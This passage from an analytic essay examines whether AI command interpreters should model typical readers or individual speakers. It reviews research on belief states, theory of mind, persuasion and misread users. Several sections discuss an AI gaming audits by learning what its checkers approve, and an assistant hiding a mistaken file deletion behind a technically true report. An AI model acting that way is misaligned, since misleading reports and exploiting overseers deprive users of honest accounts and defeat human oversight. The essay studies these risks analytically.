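where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This list is called a belief state, though it has nothing to do with anybody's opinions.

One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. After seeing "01", an observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing "10", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certainly 0 in the first case and may be 1 in the second. An observer who treated the two histories alike would predict the next digit as well as possible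 but make avoidable errors after that. In general, the best predictor of a whole sequence has to distinguish all pasts that lead to different probabilities for what follows.

Shai and colleagues found these distinctions inside trained networks. For a process with three hidden states, a linear map from the network's 64 internal values recovered the predicted arrangement of belief states, which is a fractal. A second process had 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched distances between the next-symbol predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network kept information that it would need only to predict later symbols.

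An interpreter that reads one command, returns one set of shares and stops has no later symbols to prepare for, but a language model trained to continue text does. Two speakers might type the same next word and then diverge, so the model predicts better if it distinguishes them from the start. Shai and colleagues suggest that users are like separate components of the process that generates the text, and that a model has to infer from context which one it is dealing with. They didn't test this on users. If they are right, training an interpreter from scratch on readers' labels rewards it for tracking only what affects readers' interpretations, while fine-tuning a language model starts from a network that was rewarded for telling individual speakers apart. In practice almost every designer would choose fine-tuning, because a few thousand labels are far too few to teach a network English.

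The mathematical result behind the experiment is about recurrent networks that predict optimally. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for transformers it only motivates a hypothesis. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and they did not test whether the networks carry out the update above. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without arranging its belief states in this linear way. So good prediction doesn't require this arrangement, even though training produced it in the experiment.

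Newer work has moved towards realistic models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They then trained probes, which are simple predictors that estimate a quantity from a network's internal values. The best probe for each combination of model and process recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The models also use this information, since their predictions got much worse when the researchers overwrote that part of the network's state with an unrelated belief state, but stayed about as good as before when they wrote in the correct one. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and modelling a process that generates letters is very different from modelling a person.

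The effect is smaller in more natural text. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking prose while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its choice of words. The variable moved only between neighbouring values on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it had trained on text in which the variable jumped to any value at random and so could not have learned the ring. Most of the apparent tracking therefore required only adding up local cues, and only 0.08 seems to have come from having learned how the variable moves. This is similar to Povinelli's argument that apparent mind-reading can come from responding to observable cues.

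### What general agents must contain

Another theorem appears to go further. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is competent enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A world model here is an estimate, for every action and every pair of states, of the probability $p$ that the action leads from the first state to the second. If the agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ consecutive sub-goals at a rate no worse than $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible, then its choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability, with

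$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an outcome has a true probability of one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 with $n = 51$ and about 0.05 with $n = 201$.

The proof includes a method for extracting the model. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting an outcome at most $k$ times in a number of tries and getting it more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice flips gives a rough estimate of how often the outcome occurs.

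The theorem assumes an agent that doesn't randomise and an environment with finitely many states, unchanging probabilities, a route from every state to every other, and nothing hidden from the agent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the requirement that nothing be hidden and allows agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Richens and colleagues point out that they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and neither proof shows that the agent uses the model to plan.

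Their second theorem is more relevant to an interpreter. It covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Such an agent can act optimally even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. An interpreter that returns an answer and stops resembles a myopic agent, though neither theorem covers it, because it makes predictions and doesn't act to achieve goals. The first theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the interpreter must model the speaker.

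The case is different for an assistant built around the interpreter if it completes long projects that depend on whether the user approves each step, answers its questions or changes her instructions. She is then part of its environment, and an assistant that reliably reached such goals would have to encode how she tends to respond. This is an analogy and not a proof, because a real user's habits change as she works with the assistant, so she doesn't satisfy the assumptions. The experimenter could extract a forecast of her behaviour, but it would remain unclear whether anything in the assistant represented her beliefs, for the reason Povinelli gave.

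### What researchers have found in language models

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether language models connect beliefs with meaning. It examines whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what somebody means beyond the literal words. The researchers first gave 48 open models 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatics. Accuracy on the two correlated at $r = 0.68$, which is unsurprising on its own because larger models tend to do better at everything. However, after controlling for model size and type, accuracy on mental states predicted pragmatic accuracy better than accuracy on two general language tests did.

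They then borrowed a method from neuroscience. In 20 of the models, they looked for units that responded differently to stories about minds and to similar stories without them. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look first. In a control story, a printed bus schedule has gone out of date, and the question is what the schedule shows. The researchers selected at most 1% of each model's units and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that responded almost equally to both kinds of story.

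Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on both mental-state and pragmatic questions, but only slightly more than switching off the comparison units did. On the scale of the regression Tsvilodub and colleagues used, the drop was 0.25 for mental states, 0.06 more than in the comparison, and 0.30 for pragmatics, 0.07 more. Switching off the comparison units therefore did roughly three quarters as much damage. They also couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability, and accuracy at tracking where objects were fell about as much as accuracy on the social tasks. The units they had picked out with stories about irony and deceit lacked the predicted effect, though these ought to matter most for reading a speaker's meaning. They rightly call their evidence suggestive.

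Probes give clearer evidence that models represent beliefs internally in some form. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true from a story character's point of view, and altering those activations changed the model's answers to theory-of-mind questions. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations improve with model size and fine-tuning, but small changes to the prompt can disturb them.

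Those probes concern characters in stories. The most relevant work on models of the user is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024), which trained probes on an open chatbot to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation. Changing these internal estimates changed the chatbot's replies. This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot forms a picture of its user without being asked to, but the picture consists of broad categories. Knowing that a user is a middle-aged graduate wouldn't tell an assistant that she keeps unmarked versions of her proposals.

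### When the ability breaks down

Language models do worse on unfamiliar stories, which makes the evidence that they model minds look less consistent. Getachew and Saparov (2025) wrote a program that generates stories about people moving between rooms, described in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*. GPT-4 scored 100% on the classic puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's toy after Sally leaves the room, but 75% on random stories of the same length. The reasoning model R1 fell from 100% to 87%. Students averaged 96% on the generated stories.

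In stories of 100 events, the two researchers asked where one character thinks a second character thinks a third one is. For comparison, they asked where the third character went after all three had been in the same room, a question about events that has the same answer. Every model they tested did worse on the belief question, including GPT-5.4 from 2026, which beat GPT-4 by only nine percentage points. When models named a wrong place, it was often the first room where the characters had met, which looks like a shortcut.

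The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the question about events mentions the meeting that settles the answer, while the question about beliefs requires the model to work out which meeting matters. Some of the gap may come from this extra search rather than from reasoning about minds.

de Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models and a version of Claude with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning made Claude less likely to stumble over altered wording. Yet all five systems scored zero on one modified task, and four of the five scored zero on another. In a story from the first, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a classic false-belief task. The expected answer was different, presumably because a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view when Adu comes back. These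 models date from 2025, and later ones may see the point. But the mistake is instructive, because it is what one would expect from a system that has amortised the familiar puzzle. de Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

Such failures have made some researchers doubt whether stories can measure the ability. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead, with 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people. In one game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers compared three mathematical descriptions of how the employee might choose. In the first, the employee learns only which choices have been rewarded. In the second,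 the employee also tracks what the employer has been doing, and in the third, the employee anticipates how the employer will react to the employee's own choices. The third description fitted people's choices best. The language models varied widely by provider and size. In a second game, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent and outperformed people.

This method is an improvement because it tests an explanation that involves the opponent against one that doesn't. Povinelli's problem remains, though, since every employer was a computer program with no beliefs to read, and an agent could do well by learning how the program reacted. An agent's score can also be a poor guide to how well it predicts its opponent. When the researchers prompted a DeepSeek model to predict the employer's move before choosing, its average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, but its predictions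 were no better than chance.

Failures on odd stories matter less for an interpreter model than in the debate over whether machines understand people. The model only has to match readers on commands that users actually type, and a mix of partial belief-tracking and shortcuts might do that well. But given these failures, good performance on ordinary commands is not enough to show that a model has a general, reliable representation of what speakers believe.

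### A reader, a typical speaker or this speaker

"Modelling minds" covers several things that a network might contain, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The broken heater shows how they differ:

| What the network models | What it would represent in the heater story |
|---|---|
| A generic reader | How many readers will take the remark as a request |
| A generic speaker | Whether somebody who says this knows that the heater is broken, and what she probably wants |
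| This speaker (a speaker model) | That this passenger never asks for things directly, so her remarks about the cold are requests |

Any accurate interpreter models the generic reader in the sense that it predicts what readers will say a command means. It doesn't need to represent how readers reach their answers, so even a lookup table has enough of a reader model for the task.

Interpreters built from large language models probably contain a model of a generic speaker, but this has not been established. To predict readings accurately, the network must register whatever tells readers what a speaker knows, and the probes for characters' beliefs suggest that language models often represent such knowledge in a form that influences their answers. But there is little causal evidence that these representations affect how the models understand remarks, and a network could make many of the same predictions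 from a collection of separate cues.

Neither the optimal-predictor argument nor the theorems imply that the interpreter must model the speaker. An interpreter that sees only the command and an ordinary setting has almost nothing to build such a model from except what her wording and files reveal. A chatbot does form a rough model of the user over a long conversation. An interpreter fine-tuned from that chatbot would probably inherit this ability, and might use it as soon as a designer added the user's earlier messages to the context.

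An experiment could go further than the existing ones by starting with many stories like the one about the heater, along with readers' answers, and varying whether the speaker sees the obstacle, hears about it or reads a note. Researchers would use only the stories in which she sees it to locate the part of the network's state that distinguishes knowing from not knowing. They would then copy that part from a story in which she knows into stories in which nobody has told her and she has read no note. If the predicted share of requests falls from around 76% towards 30%, the network uses a common representation of what a speaker knows. If copying lowers the share only in the stories about seeing, the network has probably learned separate rules for separate cues.

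The same study should include a version of the goggles experiment. The prompt could include an invented rule, such as that everyone in this office with a blue badge has read the fault log, and then mention only the speaker's badge. The researchers should also check that the copying doesn't change the network's answer to whether the heater is broken. Otherwise they may have altered its record of events rather than of what the speaker knows.

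Detecting a speaker model requires different users. Researchers could show the interpreter earlier messages from several people, chosen so that readers who see the same messages still divide over the command in the same way. Let $Z$ be the network's internal state, $S$ the identity of the speaker and $Q$ the readers' distribution. A network that kept only what it needed would have

$$I(Z; S \mid Q) = 0,$$

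which means that once the readers' answers are known, its state gives no further information about who is speaking. Real networks will almost certainly fail this, if only because they retain people's spelling habits, so the researchers would also have to alter the leftover information and see whether the predicted reading moves. If it moves towards what that particular user meant while readers' answers stay where they were, the network is using a speaker model, and it has also stopped predicting the typical reading.

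## Which dangers of mind-modelling does a typical-reader system avoid?

An interpreter model is a model of people even if it contains nothing about the user. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) defines human models to include anything an AI learns from what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of, as well as attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking. Predicting readers' answers fits that definition, so the paper's reasons for avoiding human models also apply to an interpreter model. The question is whether they apply less strongly to it than to a speaker model.

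Kumar and Garrabrant worry about simulated beings that can suffer, unintended agents inside the system, audits that lose their value, and bugs, including bugs that lead to manipulation. Arbital's list of dangers that a behaviourist genie might avoid overlaps with this one, but adds runaway self-improvement and the modelling of hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Those two dangers concern AI minds, so predicting how office workers read commands has little effect on either.

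### Beings and agents inside the model

A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling humans makes mind crime more likely, because the models may share whatever makes humans matter morally.

A speaker model seems more likely to involve a simulation detailed enough to matter morally, because details of the user's memories, moods and plans all help to predict what she wants. Predicting how many readers will choose A, B or C requires much less detail. But a typical-reader system could make that prediction by simulating a hundred readers, each with a personality and a history, much as Arbel did with his 127 personas. If such simulations ever became detailed enough to matter morally, this method would create a hundred beings per command, where a speaker model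 would create one. A network that directly outputs the share of readers choosing each option is safer.

Arbital's proposal also calls for a test that recognises computations that are not persons. The test would have to cover every model the AI might build, resist loopholes, and still let through enough models for the AI to be useful. With a fixed interpreter, designers could run the test once, on one network, instead of each time the assistant builds a model of a new user.

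A related worry is that modelling people could produce unintended agents. Predicting what a goal-directed person will do can turn into a search through possible predictors, some of which are also goal-directed, possibly with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling human preferences increases this risk only slightly. Predicting which files one user will need next month requires modelling her plans, whereas a reader who picks A thinks for a few seconds and plans very little, so a predictor of readers has little planning to copy. Using the typical reading therefore probably reduces this danger, though the danger was already small.

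### Audits and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate their third worry with an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People check the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transport but little about people, a design that looks good to the checkers probably is good. If it also knows what looks good to them, it may have found a bad design that they like.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs are good and the checkers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, 90% of approved designs are good. If the AI's knowledge of the checkers raises their approval of bad designs to 60%, only 60% of approved designs are good, even though the AI designs transit systems as well as before.

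Separating the interpreter from the planner protects this kind of audit, as long as the planner knows little about people. Auditing the interpretation is harder. The interpreter has learned to predict how typical readers would judge a response to a command. If a designer asks office workers whether the assistant obeyed "Delete the old drafts" by deleting versions 1 and 2, most will therefore say yes, but their approval is no evidence that the user meant those versions.

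A typical-reader system has learned nothing about the user, so she is still an independent check on it. A system with a model of the speaker would know what satisfies her, which would make her approval weaker evidence. This is a real advantage for the typical-reader system, because the user's check is the one most worth protecting.

Even with a typical-reader system, designers who keep rejecting and repairing it until it passes will tend to end up with one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a model of its judges.

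They argue that a faulty system does more harm if it knows what people care about. Their toy example is an AI whose objective has been given the wrong sign. An interpreter with this bug would choose C, the least popular reading, which happens to be what our user meant. A speaker model with the same bug would look for whatever she would hate most. If a system has an accurate record of somebody's values and cares about them, outsiders can also extract concessions from it by threatening what that person values. An interpreter that only ranks readings of a command gives them much less to threaten.

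### Manipulation without knowing the person

Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so a fairly small design error could turn an assistant that understands people into one that exploits them.

An interpreter model can do some of this without knowing anything about the user, if a system runs it in reverse. The system picks the reading $i^*$ that it wants people to adopt and searches for the words most likely to produce it:

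$$u^* = \arg\max_u \hat q(i^* \mid u, c).$$

The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model similarly picks words that will give her listener the right idea. An assistant could use the search to write more clearly, or to deceive by finding true sentences that most readers will misunderstand. Suppose the assistant has deleted the letter by mistake, along with versions 1 and 2. "I deleted versions 1 and 2" is true, but nearly everyone will take it to mean that it deleted nothing else.

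Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, described a general method in which an AI writes many candidate replies and sends the one expected to persuade best, and compared it to having a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the method in experiments where chatbots argued about politics with 76,977 UK adults. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose among 12 or 20 candidates at each turn.

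Choosing replies this way with two open Llama models moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also nine facts such as age, education and party. By comparison, telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over telling it to be persuasive.

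If these results carry over to assistants, leaving out the speaker model removes only a small part of the danger of persuasion. I give this conclusion some weight, but not too much.

 

The reward model was given the conversation so far, and half the time the personal data too, so it was not purely a model of people in general. A dozen survey answers also reveal much less about a speaker than an assistant could learn in a year of working with them. The evidence is mixed, too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

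Newer experiments show how persuasive a general-purpose method can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The main comparisons did not vary what the AI knew about each person. In the political conversations, the models simply followed instructions to argue with information and beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. Their advantage over people was significant in 45 of the 49 listener subgroups examined.

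The models' advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims they make. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. But among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

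*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a persuader needs to know the target's mind. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Two of the nine facts would win the target over and two others would spoil the attempt, so revealing everything failed. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask or guess. The target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table gives success rates for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and for human persuaders.

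| Target | o3, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind hidden | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target's mind was hidden, o3 did no better against the bot than a persuader who revealed facts at random, but it persuaded about half of the people. It rarely asked them what they knew or valued. With people who had their own values, it won 66% of games overall, but the facts it revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 12%. Much of its success must have come from something other than choosing facts to suit the target, such as changing how much people cared about an issue.

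The rise from 43% to 94% is weaker evidence against speaker models than it looks, because it comes from only 23 and 18 games and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. The rise from 6% to 65% against the bot is much more reliable, with about 200 games in each condition.

A speaker model probably matters more for deceiving one person than for persuading many, so the bot result need not conflict with the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments. A good general argument can persuade many people, but in Moore and colleagues' game the persuader has to know which true facts to keep from the target. Similarly, an assistant trying to hide the loss of the letter would be helped by knowing whether the user remembers the letter and where she is likely to look.

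The rest of the danger depends more on where the interpreter's output goes. An interpreter that only reads commands can't help choose the words the user sees. The risk returns if the planner can query it about how readers would take any sentence, because the planner can then run the search described above. A designer can limit those queries to the user's command and keep the interpreter away from outgoing messages. But this offers little protection if a general-purpose language model writes the messages, since that model can already persuade people by itself.

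### Is it worth avoiding human models at all?

Paul Christiano wrote the sceptical comment on the behaviourist genie, according to an archived copy of the Arbital entry. He doubted that people would accept such a loss of usefulness, and he thought the idea could wait until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He thought it would matter only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed, and if either one well-coordinated group took over the world or the whole world became very well coordinated. An interpreter model partly addresses his objection by restoring some of the lost usefulness. It doesn't remove the need for coordination, because a competitor can still sell an assistant that gets to know its users, and many people will prefer it.

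A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay generalizes the objection about usefulness. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of things an AI might do, so the most useful AI will be the one with the most of this information. But that AI will also understand people very well, which brings back all the dangers its designers wanted to avoid.

The drafts example suggests that the cost varies with the command. There are 16 ways to keep or delete four files, so if all were equally likely, picking the right one would take 4 bits. If users mean A, B and C in the same 70/20/10 proportions as readers choose them, knowing those shares leaves only

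$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}.$$

The readers have supplied the other 2.84, and the user can supply the rest by answering one multiple-choice question. For "Delete whatever I won't need", readers could supply far less, so the assistant would have to ask about almost every file.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that they find it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans, and they point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. They also advise designers to model humans very well or not at all, which counts against a compromise like the interpreter model. The best defence of the compromise is that the designer can confine the human model to one narrow component. That defence is weaker if the interpreter starts out as a language model, because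 language models are trained on human text, the kind of data that Kumar and Garrabrant expect to produce human models by default.

A rule against human models would also mean giving up a valuable safeguard, human oversight of how an AI thinks. In a conversation with Garrabrant (*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, Bensinger 2021), Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that people may be able to make an AI much safer through such oversight, but that the AI will probably learn about people in order to satisfy them.

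Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks and that both deserve work, but that far fewer people work on avoiding human models. He conceded that avoiding them carries its own risk, because an AI that has to discover how to reason, instead of learning it from people, searches a larger space of ways to think and is more likely to find unwanted agents there. Shah still saw little chance of success with very little human modelling, though he favoured steering AI towards fields like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

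The same trade-off appears when our user complains that the assistant deleted the wrong files. If the designer trains the system directly on her correction, it starts to learn what she in particular means by "old drafts". The designer can prevent this by having a panel of readers relabel the command instead, but most of them will choose A again, so her correction will have no effect.

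## Who is misread, and how often?

A designer might accept that our user's complaint has no effect if almost nobody else were in her position. But a low overall share of misread users isn't enough to justify this, because the assistant can still misread those few people nearly every time.

### Two groups of users

Suppose an assistant serves a company where 80% of the users are sales staff and 20% are archivists. All of them type "Delete the old drafts in this folder", but they tend to mean different things by it:

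| | Share of users | Mean A | Mean B | Mean C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | 80% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Archivists | 20% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

An assistant that always acts on A misreads 15% of the sales staff and 90% of the archivists. Out of every 100 users, that is 12 sales staff and 18 archivists, or 30% overall. Archivists are a fifth of the users but account for most of the mistakes.

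Suppose the assistant knows only which group each user belongs to. It chooses A for sales staff and B for archivists, which lowers the overall error to 20% and the error for archivists from 90% to 40%. Out of every 100 users, it now correctly interprets the twelve archivists who meant B but misreads the two who meant A. If our user were an archivist, the assistant would still misread her because she meant C, but it would delete only one file she wanted to keep, version 1, instead of two.

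The same calculation works for any number of groups. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of users in group $g$, and $p_g(i)$ the share of that group who mean reading $i$. The benefit of knowing the group is

$$G = \sum_g \pi_g \max_i p_g(i) \;-\; \max_i \sum_g \pi_g\, p_g(i).$$

The first term is how often the assistant is right if it uses each group's favourite reading, here 80%. The second is how often it is right if it uses one reading for everybody, here 70%. If $i^*$ is the most common meaning overall, the gap can also be written as

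$$G = \sum_g \pi_g \big[\max_i p_g(i) - p_g(i^*)\big].$$

Each group contributes its size multiplied by how much more often its members mean the group's favourite than the overall favourite. The sales staff contribute nothing, and the archivists contribute $0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.1$.

$G$ can be zero even when one group is misread much more often than another. If 40% of archivists meant A, 35% meant B and 25% meant C, the assistant would misread 60% of them. A would still be the best guess for an archivist, so knowing the group wouldn't help.

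The formula also shows why designers can easily overlook a small group. If archivists were 5% of users instead of 20%, the share of all users misread by always choosing A would fall from 30% to about 19%, even though the assistant would still misread 90% of archivists.

Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, warned that averages can hide unhappy minorities in this way, then checked for the problem in 32 million views of results pages by 4 million users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Older users looked considerably more satisfied than younger ones on the raw measures. Most of the variation disappeared after the researchers controlled for differences in what people searched for, leaving men and women equally satisfied and older users slightly more satisfied than younger ones.

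This is reassuring about age and gender, but less so about atypical speakers. To compare users who wanted the same thing, one of the three methods kept only the views in which the user ended up at the most popular result for that query, which excludes everybody who typed the same words but wanted something else. Age and gender may also be the wrong way to divide users, since the relevant difference in our example is whether somebody works in the archive.

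### Agreement among readers

So far, readers and speakers have divided in the same proportions, but they may not always do so. Suppose all hundred readers choose A, while 70% of speakers mean A, 20% mean B and 10% mean C. An interpreter model that gives A a probability of 1 predicts the readers perfectly but misreads 30% of speakers. Deleting a file only when enough readers would delete it doesn't help, because every reader would delete versions 1 and 2.

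If $p(i)$ is the share of speakers who mean interpretation $i$, a system that follows the interpretation $i^*$ favoured by most readers is right a fraction $p(i^*)$ of the time, however large that majority of readers is.

If two readers disagree about what a command means, at least one of them is wrong about what the speaker meant. So if pairs of readers agree a fraction $a$ of the time, at least $(1-a)/2$ of individual readings must be wrong. For example, when readers split 70/20/10 among three interpretations, two readers picked at random agree 54% of the time, so at least 23% of readings are wrong. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because readers who all agree could all be mistaken.

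To measure how often people are misread, researchers need *author labels*, which are the writers' own interpretations of their words. They also need to know why authors and readers interpret the words differently, because the reason affects whether the same person will be misread in the same way again.

### Why speakers depart from the typical reading

| Cause | Example | When the problem recurs |
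|---|---|---|
| Private vocabulary | She calls anything marked "draft" an old draft | Whenever she uses the phrase |
| Dialect or second language | A German speaker asks to keep "the actual version", meaning the current one | With other speakers of the same background |
| Unusual goal | She wants unmarked versions as a record of how the text developed | As long as she has the goal |
| Slip | She types "old" when she meant "odd" | Rarely |
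| Shared history | "The old drafts" is what she and a colleague call one particular batch | Whenever she forgets that the assistant wasn't there |

Our user has an unusual goal and a partly private vocabulary. Knowing a speaker's group helps most with dialects, second languages and the shared vocabulary of a profession. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, describes how differences in expertise can lead people to know different things about words. Knowing the group helps much less with a goal that only one person has.

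Ordinary readers correct many slips, such as the typo in "delte the old drafts." The dangerous slips are the ones that produce another sensible command, because nothing looks wrong.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people differ in what they mean by common words, using ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 people was given one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other items from the same list, and chose the item in each pair that was more similar to the target. One question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

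The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into clusters. The method allows for inconsistency in each person's answers and adds a cluster only when the data justify it. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal.

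A second experiment with 1,000 people used different questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and found similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These numbers greatly overstate how often commands go wrong, because a difference in meaning matters to an assistant only when it changes which action is right. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful will delete the same photographs if asked to delete the pictures of seals. *Mind Melds*, a study of how verbal labels bring people's concepts into line, makes the general point that people who share a language must agree at least somewhat in their concepts. "Old" is more likely to cause trouble than "seal", because people have to decide at what age something counts as old.

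More worryingly, people were poor at judging how many others shared their answers. Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would answer as they did. On most questions, they guessed about two thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even people whose answer was rare tended to think they were in the majority. A user who means something unusual by "old drafts" will therefore often not realize that she should explain it.

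According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement on the study of abstract concepts, studies of how people in general understand words assume that individual quirks will "wash out". An interpreter model also averages away individual differences in commands, because it learns how readers respond on the whole.

### Asking people what they searched for

Web search studies are the closest to commands among those that compare authors' labels with third-party labels, because a query is like a very short command and the person who typed it usually knows what she wanted. These studies measured people and search engines from more than a decade ago, so they are evidence about how well outsiders understand strangers, not about current assistants.

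Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked paid assessors in the United States to pick queries from their own Google histories, and collected 23,530 queries. For each query used in an experiment, they showed two lists of ten results to its owner and five randomly chosen assessors. Each person picked the list they would prefer if they had typed the query. Nobody was told whose query it was, though owners could remember their own.

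In five of the six experiments, the researchers made one of the lists worse on average. In one, they swapped two of Google's top five results with two from the bottom half of the first page. An assessor scored 1 for choosing the better list, −1 for the worse one and 0 for no preference.

Owners scored higher in all five experiments, by between 0.003 and 0.049 points. The difference was statistically significant in three of them. A difference of 0.049 is equivalent to about five in every hundred assessors switching from no preference to the better list. This advantage is small, but it can save a lot of work. When the worse list came from dropping the third word of the query, 24 owners were enough to show which list was better, compared with 43 non-owners.

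The design probably understates what owners know. The researchers relied on Google's usual ranking to decide which list was better, so "better" meant better for people in general. An owner with an unusual purpose might rightly prefer the other list and lose a point for it. The researchers also asked people to leave out highly personal queries, and the queries they got had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's logs, so the experiment missed some of the most private queries and many slips.

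The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to how ordinary users behaved when Google tried it on live traffic. Non-owners' labels would mislead a designer in a case like this, but Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was, so outsiders can't check their interpretation.

They also mention an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, who found that comparisons of search systems came out much the same whether or not the judges had written the topics themselves. Her topics came from a research collection and described the information need in some detail. Strangers may do nearly as well as authors when the author has written out what she wants, but a short command gives them much less information.

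Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked what each person wanted from a query instead of which results were better in general. Their example is "CHI", which could refer to Chicago, an investment fund, the energy that acupuncturists talk about, or a conference on human-computer interaction. They collected ratings for 699 queries and compared the best ranking for everybody with a ranking tailored to each person. They found a large difference, which they call the "potential for personalization". This is the same idea as $G$, with each person as her own group.

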